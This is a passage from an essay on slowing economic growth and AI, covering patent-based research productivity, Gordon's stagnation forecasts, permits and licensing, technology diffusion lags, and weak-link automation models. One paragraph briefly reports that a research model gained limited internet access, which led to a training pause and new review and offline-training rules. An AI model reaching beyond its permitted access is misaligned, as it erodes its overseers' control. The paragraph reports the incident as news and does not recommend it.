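A deeper objection is that nobody in this debate has observed ideas directly. Bloom and his co-authors infer them from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. An essay in Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who keep producing better seeds that farmers don't buy. Crop yields would stagnate, and research productivity would seem to fall, even though the breeders were as inventive as ever.

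In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) try to tell whether each dollar of research now produces fewer ideas or each idea produces less growth. They use patents to count ideas, and match US patents with Census Bureau records on private employers from 1977 to 2021. Research yields less growth in their data too, since research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

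One study finds no general decline in the number of patents firms get per research dollar. By the end of the study period, firms were getting about 1.5 times as many patents per inflation-adjusted dollar as in the late 1970s. Per dollar, they also got more patents that other firms cite and more "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

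Earlier studies had found a fall in patents per researcher, perhaps partly because much of that work covered only manufacturers or companies listed on the stock market. Among listed companies, patents per research dollar ended lower than they started. But manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70% to 30%, as invention moved to software, professional services and other industries.

The average could hide a fall in what an extra dollar achieves, so Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% went on to produce about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, such a firm produced about 4.6% more. Returns within a firm still diminish, since 10% more spending brings less than 10% more patents, but they diminish less than before.

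In their third test, which is closest to β, they check whether all firms produce fewer patents over time, after accounting for how much research each firm does. They ran it 18 times, with different measures of research and patents, and found a clear long-run decline only twice. However, one of the two is the most obvious version, which compares ordinary patents with research spending. Fort and her co-authors acknowledge that in this version patents grew noticeably more slowly than spending alone would predict.

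The link between patents and firms' growth seems to have strengthened. In the late 1970s, when a firm's patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The part of firms' growth that patents don't explain, however, rose until the early 1990s and then declined steadily, ending close to its level in the late 1970s.

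Fort and her co-authors suspect that ideas now spread less between firms, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals away from their inventions. They haven't tested this. Their data also leave out sales by US firms' foreign operations, so a company that designs its products in the United States but makes them in Asia may appear to gain less from its research than it does.

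### What patents can and cannot show

Patents record inventions directly, so economists can use them to study research without assuming that problems in research cause every slowdown in growth. But firms keep many inventions secret, and patents vary enormously in value. Changes in patent law can also raise the number of patents without any change in what researchers discover. Citations and text comparisons help filter out trivial patents, but they measure a patent's influence on later patents, not its contribution to productivity.

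An earlier draft of the paper by Fort and her co-authors included a measure based on share prices, which according to Asterisk showed that the average patent had become less valuable to the company that owned it. Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets no longer reward good technology as they used to. The decline could also mean that patents have become easier to get and less useful, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

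Rising patents per dollar are compatible with a β of 3.1, because β measures the research effort needed to raise TFP, not to produce patents. Suppose that doubling the stock of patented ideas raises TFP by only 25%. Each researcher could then produce the same number of patents every year indefinitely, and TFP growth of 1% a year would still require research effort to grow by 3.1% a year. The 1.2 to 3.7 points that Fort and her co-authors find for 10 points of patent growth suggest a link about this weak, though these figures describe individual firms and leave out what firms learn from each other.

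The remaining disagreement is about why so many new ideas add so little to productivity. The effect of each idea may naturally shrink as the economy grows, because a patent that improves one product among millions makes less difference to a large economy than to a small one. Or firms may be failing to use good ideas, in which case better competition or faster adoption could raise growth without any extra research.

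The timing suggests that failing markets are not the whole explanation. The growth that patents don't explain began to decline only in the 1990s, whereas research effort has been growing faster than productivity since the 1930s. Part of the early rise in measured effort may have come from informal inventors moving into company laboratories, where they were counted in statistics, but a 23-fold rise is too large for this to explain fully. Failing markets are a more plausible cause of the slowdown in recent decades than of the long-run trend.

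### What more researchers would achieve

If ideas are scarce, AI that could do researchers' work would directly relieve the shortage. But a single increase in research effort would speed up growth only temporarily. Suppose research effort suddenly increased tenfold and then went on growing by 3.1% a year. With λ at 1, TFP growth would jump from 1% a year to 10%, then fall back towards 1% as the easier discoveries ran out. Technology would end up about 2.1 times as advanced as it would have been without the jump.

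For growth to stay high, the number of automated researchers has to keep multiplying. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a decade in which effective research effort grows about fivefold every year. With β at 2.4 and λ at ¾, TFP ends the decade about 50 times higher, an increase that would take more than 300 years at the old pace. The equation was estimated from data in which research effort grew about 4% a year, and this scenario has effort growing a hundred times faster, so the result shows what the equation implies more reliably than it predicts what would happen.

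The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors now make their first invention at an older age and work in larger teams, because there is more to learn before they can add anything new. Machines that can learn a whole field quickly might avoid that burden and so face a lower β than people do. They would not have this advantage if research gets harder simply because the remaining discoveries require more experiments.

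If the main problem is that firms don't use the ideas they already have, adding automated researchers would raise growth less. AI would then contribute mainly by helping firms adopt what others have invented. Fort and her co-authors mention AI itself as an idea that could raise productivity in many industries at once, unless the structure of markets prevents this.

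## How society and institutions slow growth

A country with plenty of new ideas can still grow slowly if a smaller share of its people are of working age, its laws forbid better methods, or its firms take decades to reorganise around new machines. Faster research would remove few of these obstacles, so they could slow growth even if AI made ideas much easier to find.

### Inventions that happened only once

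Robert Gordon has made the best-known case that US growth will fade. *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012) divides growth since 1750 into three industrial revolutions. The first brought steam engines, cotton spinning and railways. The second, between 1870 and 1900, brought electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water with indoor plumbing. The third began in about 1960 with computers and later brought the internet.

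Gordon thinks the inventions of 1870 to 1900 were by far the most important, and that nobody can repeat most of what they did for people. In 1885, the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Running water ended that work for good. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of the Boeing 707 in 1958, and today's airliners fly slightly slower to save fuel. The growth of US output per hour follows a similar course:

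| Period | Growth of output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.3% |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4% |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5% |
| 2004–2012 | 1.3% |

Gordon argues that the second industrial revolution kept productivity growing quickly for 81 years, while the internet did so for eight. Output per hour would have reached $83.20 by 2012 if it had continued on its 1948–1972 trend, and $49.60 on the slower trend of 1972 to 1996. It actually reached $53.90, so the internet boom closed only about 13% of the gap between the two trends.

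Gordon asks audiences whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or their running water and toilets. Almost everyone chooses to keep the water and toilets. But this compares a single decade with one of the best inventions of the previous century, and most decades would do badly in that comparison. Every invention also happens only once, so the argument doesn't show how many important ones are left. Gordon accepts that innovation will continue, and quotes several famous predictions of its limits that were badly wrong.

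Gordon plays down smartphones and tablets because they mostly offer new ways to spend time, whereas earlier machines replaced human labour. AI that does paid work would count as important by that standard. In his 2018 paper *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, he still judged the effect of robots and AI to be evolutionary, because they were replacing workers slowly and in only a minority of industries. He wrote this before anyone had released a chatbot based on a large language model.

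### The headwinds

Gordon also expects social forces, which he calls headwinds, to slow growth even if innovation continues at its recent pace. The 2012 paper lists six: ageing, schooling, inequality, globalisation, energy and the environment, and debt. His follow-up, *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), keeps four and forecasts average growth over the 25 to 40 years after 2007.

| Measure | Forecast growth per year | Headwind that lowers it |
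|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1.3% | Schooling has stopped rising much |
| Output per person | 0.9% | Fewer hours worked per person, mainly through ageing |
| Income per person, bottom 99% | 0.4% | Rising inequality |
| The same after taxes and benefits | 0.2% | Public debt |

Retired people count in the population but add nothing to hours worked, so output per person grows more slowly than output per hour. Between 1965 and 1990, when millions of women took paid jobs, output per person grew faster than output per hour. In this calculation, inequality and debt change who receives the output but not the total. The growth rate to compare with GDP growth is therefore 0.9%, less than half the long-run US rate.

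At that rate, output per person would still double in 77 years. Gordon's *Secular Stagnation on the Supply Side* defines stagnation as growth at half or less of its historical pace, which is milder than near-zero growth. His 2012 paper includes a path on which growth falls to 0.2% by 2100, but he calls it a fantasy. Even on that path, income per person nearly doubles between 2007 and 2100, from $44,800 to $87,000.

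The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar case a year earlier in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). *No More Growth?* (2012), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, placed Cowen on the pessimistic side of a debate with Erik Brynjolfsson, then an economist at MIT. Cowen describes America's free land, the inventions of the late 19th century, and millions of bright children with little schooling as low-hanging fruit. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from about 6% in 1900 to about 60% in 1960, a gain that no later generation can match. Median family income doubled in the generation after World War II but rose slowly after 1973.

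Unlike Gordon, Cowen expected the stagnation to end once science produced new breakthroughs. But he doesn't expect explosive growth. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, because people and institutions would become the bottleneck.

### How the forecasts have done

US output per person grew by 1.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to official figures in FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026). In each of the previous four quarters, the annual rate was between 1.6% and 2.3%. All these rates are well above Gordon's 0.9%. His 2012 forecast of 1.4% a year from 2007 to 2027 was closer, since growth has averaged roughly 1.3% since 2007. But that average includes the deep recession of 2008 and 2009, which Gordon deliberately left out of his forecast. Without the recession,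 growth has been faster than he expected.

He was closer to right about productivity, at least for the 2010s. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts growth in output per hour at about 1.5% a year in that decade, half the rate of the boom from 1995 to 2004. Productivity growth reached 2.7% in 2024, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

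Gordon has a bet with Brynjolfsson, who wins if productivity in US private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average between the start of 2020 and the end of 2029. Brynjolfsson had not yet claimed victory in early 2026, but McAfee (2026), in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, expected him to win. McAfee is Brynjolfsson's friend and business partner.

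In 1938 the economist Alvin Hansen wrongly forecast stagnation, telling the American Economic Association that technical progress was too weak to prevent lasting mass unemployment. Finance & Development's *Whither Economic Growth?* (2017) recounts that total factor productivity grew by 1.9% a year between 1929 and 1941, and the post-war boom was still to come. Hansen mistook a shortage of demand for a shortage of inventions. Gordon is less likely to have made the same mistake, because he relies on long-run productivity figures and sets aside the recession of his own day.

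### Permits, lobbies and licences

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation points out that people who move from poor countries to the United States immediately close 40% or more of the wage gap with native-born Americans. Their skills haven't changed, so the gain must come from the technology and institutions around them. If institutions affect output that much, bad ones can hold it down.

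Permits mostly delay projects. Before a US federal agency approves a large project such as a power line, it must study the environmental effects. The White House Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that the fullest kind of study had taken 4.5 years on average since 2010. In 2023, Congress set a two-year limit for these studies. If every project in an economy growing 2% a year started 4.5 years late, output would be about 9% lower but would still grow 2% a year. With 30% annual growth, the same delay would reduce output by more than two thirds.

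Delays can also lower the growth rate itself if each round of building has to finish before the next can start. Suppose each round doubles an economy's capacity and waits 4.5 years for permits. Growth could then be at most 17% a year, however capable the machines were. Real projects overlap, so actual growth could exceed this illustrative limit.

Regulation can slow growth more over time even if it doesn't get stricter. *Whither Economic Growth?* gives Western Europe as an example. Strict rules on dismissing staff and entering markets did not prevent Europe from catching up with the United States after 1950, when growth came from copying assembly-line manufacturing. Firms had to reorganise to benefit from computers, and the same rules made that harder. By 2007, average income in the 15 older EU countries was slightly lower relative to the United States than it had been in 1973.

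Interest groups block change because its losses fall on a few people who organise, while its gains go to millions who don't. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1982 that such groups accumulate in any stable society and gradually slow its growth. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2009), Comin and Hobijn looked for their effect on the spread of 20 technologies across 23 countries over two centuries. A new technology threatens an established industry only if it replaces an older technology. Comin and Hobijn found that political institutions that make lobbying easier or harder had a much larger effect on the spread of these replacements than on the spread of other technologies. More recently, dockworkers on the US East Coast ratified a contract in 2025 that bars fully automated terminals until 2030.

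Professional licensing restricts who may do a job. About 5% of US workers needed a licence in the early 1950s, and about a quarter do now. The economist Morris Kleiner and his colleagues found in 2016 that a routine health check for a child cost 3% to 16% more in states with stricter limits on what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor. They found no sign that the stricter rules improved safety. An AI system that could examine a child as well as a doctor would face the same kind of law, so any savings would depend on when legislators changed it.

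The construction industry shows how much one sector can hold back the whole economy. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2023) found that output per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. They calculate that if it had grown by just 1% a year, output per worker in the whole economy would now be about 10% higher. Economists disagree about the cause. Edward Glaeser and colleagues argue that local planning rules keep building projects small, so builders stay small and have little reason to invest in better methods. AI needs data centres and power stations, so low productivity in construction also raises the cost of AI.

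### How long electricity took

Even without opposition from regulators or rivals, firms need time to learn how to use a new technology. In the speech *The AI Moment?*, San Francisco Federal Reserve president Daly (2026) uses electricity to show how long that can take. Scientists worked out the principles of electric power between the 1820s and the 1840s. Thomas Edison had a commercial light in 1879, and Nikola Tesla developed an alternating-current motor in the 1880s. Strong productivity growth came between 1920 and 1940, nearly a century after scientists worked out the principles and about 40 years after Tesla developed his motor.

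Much of the delay came from factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand close to the shaft, and they all stopped when it stopped. Owners who bought an electric motor often used it to turn the same shaft, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in single-storey buildings without belts overhead. This required new buildings and retrained workers, so an owner whose steam-powered factory still worked well had little reason to switch quickly. According to the historian Warren Devine, electricity drove less than 5% of the machinery in US factories in 1899, more than half in 1919 and about 80% in 1929.

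Similarly, much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from retailers and other computer users that changed how they did business, as The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes. Daly thinks banks use AI today the way early factory owners used motors. They have AI check the documents in a loan application, which saves time and money, but they haven't changed how they grant loans.

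The comparison with electricity doesn't give a single date for AI, because the date depends on where we start counting. Daly dates the foundations of AI to between the 1930s and the 1950s, and a century later is the 2030s to the 2050s. If ChatGPT in 2022 was the equivalent of Tesla's motor, adding 40 years gives the 2060s. AI also reaches users through existing computers and networks, whereas electricity needed a new grid, so McAfee expects AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies.

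Firms may take longer to reorganise around a new technology than to install it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Programmers wrote more code, but the firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, the bottleneck moved to code review, where colleagues check each change. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. A firm could remove this bottleneck by redesigning how it checks code, much as factory owners had to give up the central drive shaft to benefit fully from electric motors.

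Small firms face an additional delay because adapting AI to a task has a fixed cost, which pays off only if the firm does the task often enough. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues modelled this for computer vision (software that interprets images). They project that 23% of US firms, employing 60% of workers, will have automated such work by 2035. Counting firms would therefore greatly understate how widespread AI is.

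### Competence and coordination

AI could also be better than people at most tasks and still change the economy little if it works badly in teams. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes competence from coordination. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, while coordination is the ability to work with others, for example by passing on the details a colleague needs.

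In their worked example, output per worker in a firm depends on its competence L, its number of workers m and their average coordination y:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term is the cost of keeping more colleagues informed, less what they gain from one another's work. While y is below 1, that cost eventually outweighs the gain, so each firm has a best size of 1.75/(1 − y) − 1 workers. Doubling competence doubles output per worker at any size but doesn't change the best size. Here is what better coordination does when competence is fixed at 1:

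| Average coordination | Best number of workers | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (most people in the example) | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | about 17 | 3.9 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| Above 1 | no limit | keeps rising |

As coordination approaches 1, output per worker approaches about 5.8, roughly double the human figure. Above 1, every extra worker makes the others more productive, and a giant firm of AI agents could drive out smaller ones. Imas and colleagues call such agents "supercooperative". They admit the formula is somewhat ad hoc, and the numbers in the table matter less than the change at 1.

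The example also shows why tests of individual skill can mislead. Its two human coordinators score lowest at both coding and writing, but they earn nearly ten times what they could get outside the firm because they make everyone around them more productive. Most AI benchmarks would not measure that ability.

As evidence that AI is still below the threshold, the paper cites 2025 tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. In other tests that year, adding agents worsened performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Models have improved a great deal since, but the paper also cites OpenAI researchers who say that agents trained together easily slip into working separately. In the longer run, AI has advantages over people when working in teams, because copies of one model can hand over their entire working state without loss and have no careers to protect.

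The argument explains why AI could advance quickly while GDP barely responds, but it gives little support to a forecast of lasting stagnation. If coordination has a threshold, slow growth before AI crosses it is poor evidence about growth afterwards. The model contains no dates or growth rates, so it can't be used to predict when AI would cross the threshold. Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure.

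### A drug found with AI

Drug development combines several of these delays. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company says it went from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug in about 18 months, finishing in early 2021. Human trials began later that year.

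On 9 September 2026, Insilico announced that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The whole process would then take about ten years, with roughly 15% of that spent on discovery. If AI had found the molecule overnight, patients would get the drug 18 months earlier.

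Regulators require the trials, but deregulation could remove only part of the wait. Lung scarring progresses over months and years, and doctors need that long to see whether a drug slows it. Governments can shorten the rest when they want to. In 2020, the first Covid-19 vaccines received emergency authorisation 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, because companies ran trial phases side by side and regulators reviewed results as they came in. Infections were also common, so the trials produced results quickly.

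### Limits on AI itself

The delays so far apply to what people do with AI. In 2026, companies and governments also began to limit its development.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in August. These pauses slowed research directly, but together they lasted less than four weeks. A short pause delays a possible acceleration without making it less likely. OpenAI's new rules may matter more because they apply to every model. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and each model needs a review before staff can use it and another before release.

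Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believe they can safely release their strongest internal models. Some want training to stop, which would slow research. Others are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, which would slow only the public's use of them. The companies' researchers could still use these models to build better ones, so the gap between what AI can do and what it adds to GDP would widen. The companies couldn't keep withholding models indefinitely if they need revenue from new ones to pay for computing power.

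The voluntary White House accord of 29 September mostly affects how companies check their models. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Audits might delay some releases, but none of the reported terms limits how much computation a company may use for training.

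US chip licensing slows AI research mainly in China. Since 19 November, companies have needed a US licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, including data centres in other countries. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to that computing power entirely. The rule does little to slow progress on the strongest models, because they come from American companies, whose chip supply it doesn't restrict.

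None of these measures comes close to stopping AI research. A long halt by all the leading companies would come close, and some of their employees now want one.

### Whether competition can shorten the delays

Firms that reorganise early can take customers from those that don't. Much of the gain from new technology reaches an economy through such competition, and *Whither Economic Growth?* attributes part of Europe's lag to its weakness there. An AI-based firm could start without old processes to dismantle. But competition works poorly where licences or permits keep newcomers out, as in medicine or house-building.

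States also compete, so one country's restrictions may determine where growth happens more than whether it happens. Britain was the leading exporter of new technology in the 19th century but came to depend on American technology in the 20th. Gordon, who limits his forecast to the United States, accepts that other countries may move ahead if American growth slows. Fear of falling behind also gives governments a reason to approve power stations and data centres faster and to avoid strict limits on AI training.

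In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are exploding but still expect "long and variable lags" before GDP responds. Their doubt is about the next 10 to 15 years, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

AI could also shorten some delays. The environmental studies that took 4.5 years ran to more than 600 pages on average, and AI can draft and check documents of that length within hours. It can also help plan building sites and choose patients for trials. But much of the time is spent on public consultation, decisions by officials and lawsuits. Opponents of a project can also use AI to write objections, which gives officials more to read. Chen and Stratton's data on code review show that checking can take longer when writing takes less effort.

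Even a modest cut in permit waits could matter a great deal if AI does start to accelerate growth. In the example where capacity doubles with each round of permits, halving the wait from 4.5 years to 2.25 raises the maximum growth rate from 17% a year to 36%, which is above the threshold for explosive growth.

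## How tasks that cannot be automated hold back growth

Even if governments shorten permits and firms reorganise, output still depends on any essential task that machines can't do. Economists call such tasks weak links. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart just over a minute after launch in January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold and leaked in one of its booster rockets. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. According to Conversable Economist, the accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of economic development, in which one failed step can destroy most of a product's value. Jones also cites as weak links the supply chains that broke down during the Covid-19 pandemic and the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing computer chips.

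### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

Suppose that an economy consists of two tasks, design (D) and building (B), and starts with one unit of each. Total output is

Y = (½ × D^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. If σ is ½, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1 and the equation simplifies to Y = 2/(1/D + 1/B). Doubling design then raises output by a third, and ten times as much design raises it by 82%. Even infinite design only doubles it, because people still have to build everything. If σ is 0.3, infinite design adds just 35%. The ceiling disappears only when σ reaches 1, where enough blueprints could make up for any shortage of bricklayers.

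In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how uneven productivity growth affects prices, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Haydn's time, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has grown, or they would take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and if people keep going to them, they take a growing share of spending. Jones (2025) applied Baumol's idea to AI in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, arguing that growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

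In the two-task economy, suppose design improves by 10% a year, building improves by 1%, and σ is ½. At first, each task earns half of all income, so output grows by 5.5% a year. After about 27 years, design has improved ten times as much as building, but it has become so cheap that it earns only 9% of income. Growth has fallen to 1.8% and is heading for 1%, even though design is still improving by 10% a year. Rapid technical progress in one part of an economy can therefore end with the whole economy nearly stagnant.

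### What infinite productivity would add

Jones and Tonetti apply the same equation to a long list of tasks, and calculate what would happen if machines did some of them with infinite productivity. In a competitive economy, the share of income that a group of tasks earns equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. Call this share s. As the group's productivity goes to infinity, its part of the sum goes to zero, because the exponent is negative. A fraction 1 − s of the sum remains, and raising that to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

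new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the result as a multiple of today's output.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of GDP | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of GDP | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

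Software is only about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country 2% richer if σ is 0.5 and 0.9% richer if it is 0.3. Labour receives two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer. Infinite productivity at that work would raise output by 19% if σ is 0.3 (they give 18%) and by 50% if it is 0.5, and would more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

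If the 19% gain arrived over ten years, it would add about 1.75 percentage points to growth each year, nearly doubling the US rate for a decade, even though 19% sounds small for such an extreme assumption. Growth would then return to its old pace unless machines took over further tasks.

The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so it leaves the displaced workers idle. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, they would double the labour available for those tasks. The formula would then give a gain of about 48% instead of 19% at a σ of 0.3. Retraining accountants as electricians takes years, so the gain probably starts near 19% and rises.

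Weak links make losses much larger than gains. With σ at 0.3, infinite software would add 0.9% to output, whereas losing 90% of today's software would cut output by about half. Jones similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers, since a criminal using AI to hack the financial system would need to break only one link.

Jones nevertheless takes fast growth seriously. In his San Francisco talk, he called continued 2% growth the worst case, in which AI is merely the latest big idea that keeps growth from slowing. In his May 2026 slides, he predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In one of his examples, 17 of the 20 links in a chain become infinitely strong. If each link earns an equal share of income and σ is 0.3, output rises to about 2.3 times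 its old level and no further, because the other three links limit it.

### How much past growth came from automation

Machines have been taking over tasks for centuries, so past data should show how weak links affect growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate how much US growth since 1950 depended on automation. Their paper is still a draft and its numbers have changed, so unless otherwise noted, the figures below come from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, in which σ is 0.3.

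Either people or machines can do each task in their model, and a firm switches to machines as soon as they are cheaper. At that moment both cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the task now improves at the pace of machines instead of the pace of people. This gives

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

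where the baseline combines people's own improvement with every source of growth unrelated to automation.

Jones and Tonetti estimate the baseline from growth in output per hour, which averaged 2.3% a year from 1950 to 2023 after adjusting for changes in labour's share of income. Some of this growth came from automation, which lets the same workforce concentrate on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, automation adds x/(1−σ) to growth. Jones and Tonetti put x at 1.7%, so automation added 2.4 points, slightly more than the total. The baseline is therefore at most −0.1%. Since TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned about 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people did.

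These bounds hold only if firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks that are easy for people, such as walking and seeing, tend to be hard for machines.

No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. For each industry, the tool listed 100 or more tasks that had been needed throughout the period, such as fitting windscreens in a car factory, and estimated how much of each task machines did at ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

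Finally, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. The machines' work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, whereas it actually rose to 42%. The economy would have gained little from the fast-improving tasks and lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. In their January draft (version 0.3), they had put the loss at "essentially all" TFP growth. Individual industries would have lost less if automation had stopped in 1987, with TFP growth falling by 20% in computers, 50% in retail and 57% in motor vehicles.

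The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the calculated minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the calculation would no longer show that a freeze would have reduced TFP growth much. Changing σ matters less. With σ at 0.1, a freeze would still have eliminated at least 57% of TFP growth. In January, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

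Estimates of how much automation contributed to past growth also depend on what counts as automation. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a February talk, reports that automation caused around half of past growth. If only the moment when a task switches to machines counts, automation caused none of it. The freeze measure is the most useful for judging AI because it separates machines getting better at old tasks from machines taking on new ones. If it is even roughly right, AI that writes better code will add little to growth until machines also take over the other work that goes with coding.

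### Simulating the next two centuries

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to the model. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks, and a fixed share of the extra output pays for more research. They set β, which measures how fast research gets harder, to the equivalent of 3, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1.

In the slow simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in US business since 1950. Growth rises so gradually that it is still below 3% in 2080. Income per person is 3% higher in 2040 than it would be with steady 2% growth, 13% higher in 2060 and 35% higher in 2080.

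In the fast simulation, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, but US output per person has grown only about 2% a year since then, so the simulation's dates are too early. If the same 40-year path began in 2026, the explosion would come in the mid-2060s.

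The results have shifted between versions, though the slow simulation has stayed slow:

| Version | σ | Slow simulation: income per person in 2060, compared with steady growth | Fast simulation: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (15 January 2026) | 0.5 | 19% higher | not included |
| 0.4 (29 March 2026) | 0.3 | 13% higher | 9.6% |
| Jones's slides (1 May 2026) | not stated | 15% higher | 13% |

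According to Bayesian Investor, by July the paper used a σ of 0.2 and still projected 13% growth in 2040. Jones and Tonetti re-estimate other parameters along with σ, so the changes in the table don't show the effect of σ alone.

The very long-run outcome depends on whether machines eventually do the last few tasks. If they do, capital earns all income and growth explodes. In the slow simulation, this takes about two centuries, according to Balsinde's summary of the January figures.

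If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth first rises and then falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at their own work. Machines do everything else in almost unlimited amounts, so labour earns all the income. Growth of 0.5% is a quarter of the long-run US rate and counts as stagnation by Gordon's definition.

In the third case, the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and capital's share of income stays near 36%. Long-run growth in income per person is then

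Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly the feedback loop reinforces itself. Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 for the slow simulation. With population growth of 1% a year, growth eventually approaches 19%. With a constant population, the same formula gives zero. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes whatever the population does, and in the January version Φ was 1.40. So a modest revision to the estimates moved this case from an explosion to fast but steady growth, and a halt in population growth would turn it into stagnation.

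The three paths in the slow simulation are almost indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If the model is right, nobody could tell from this century's growth data which path the economy is on.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that improve by collecting data, and also finds that the last tasks take a long time to automate. Even if machines eventually do every task, each halving of the share left to people takes longer than the one before. When the model allows capital to accumulate, growth still explodes, but wages stagnate.

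### Computers, radiologists and programmers

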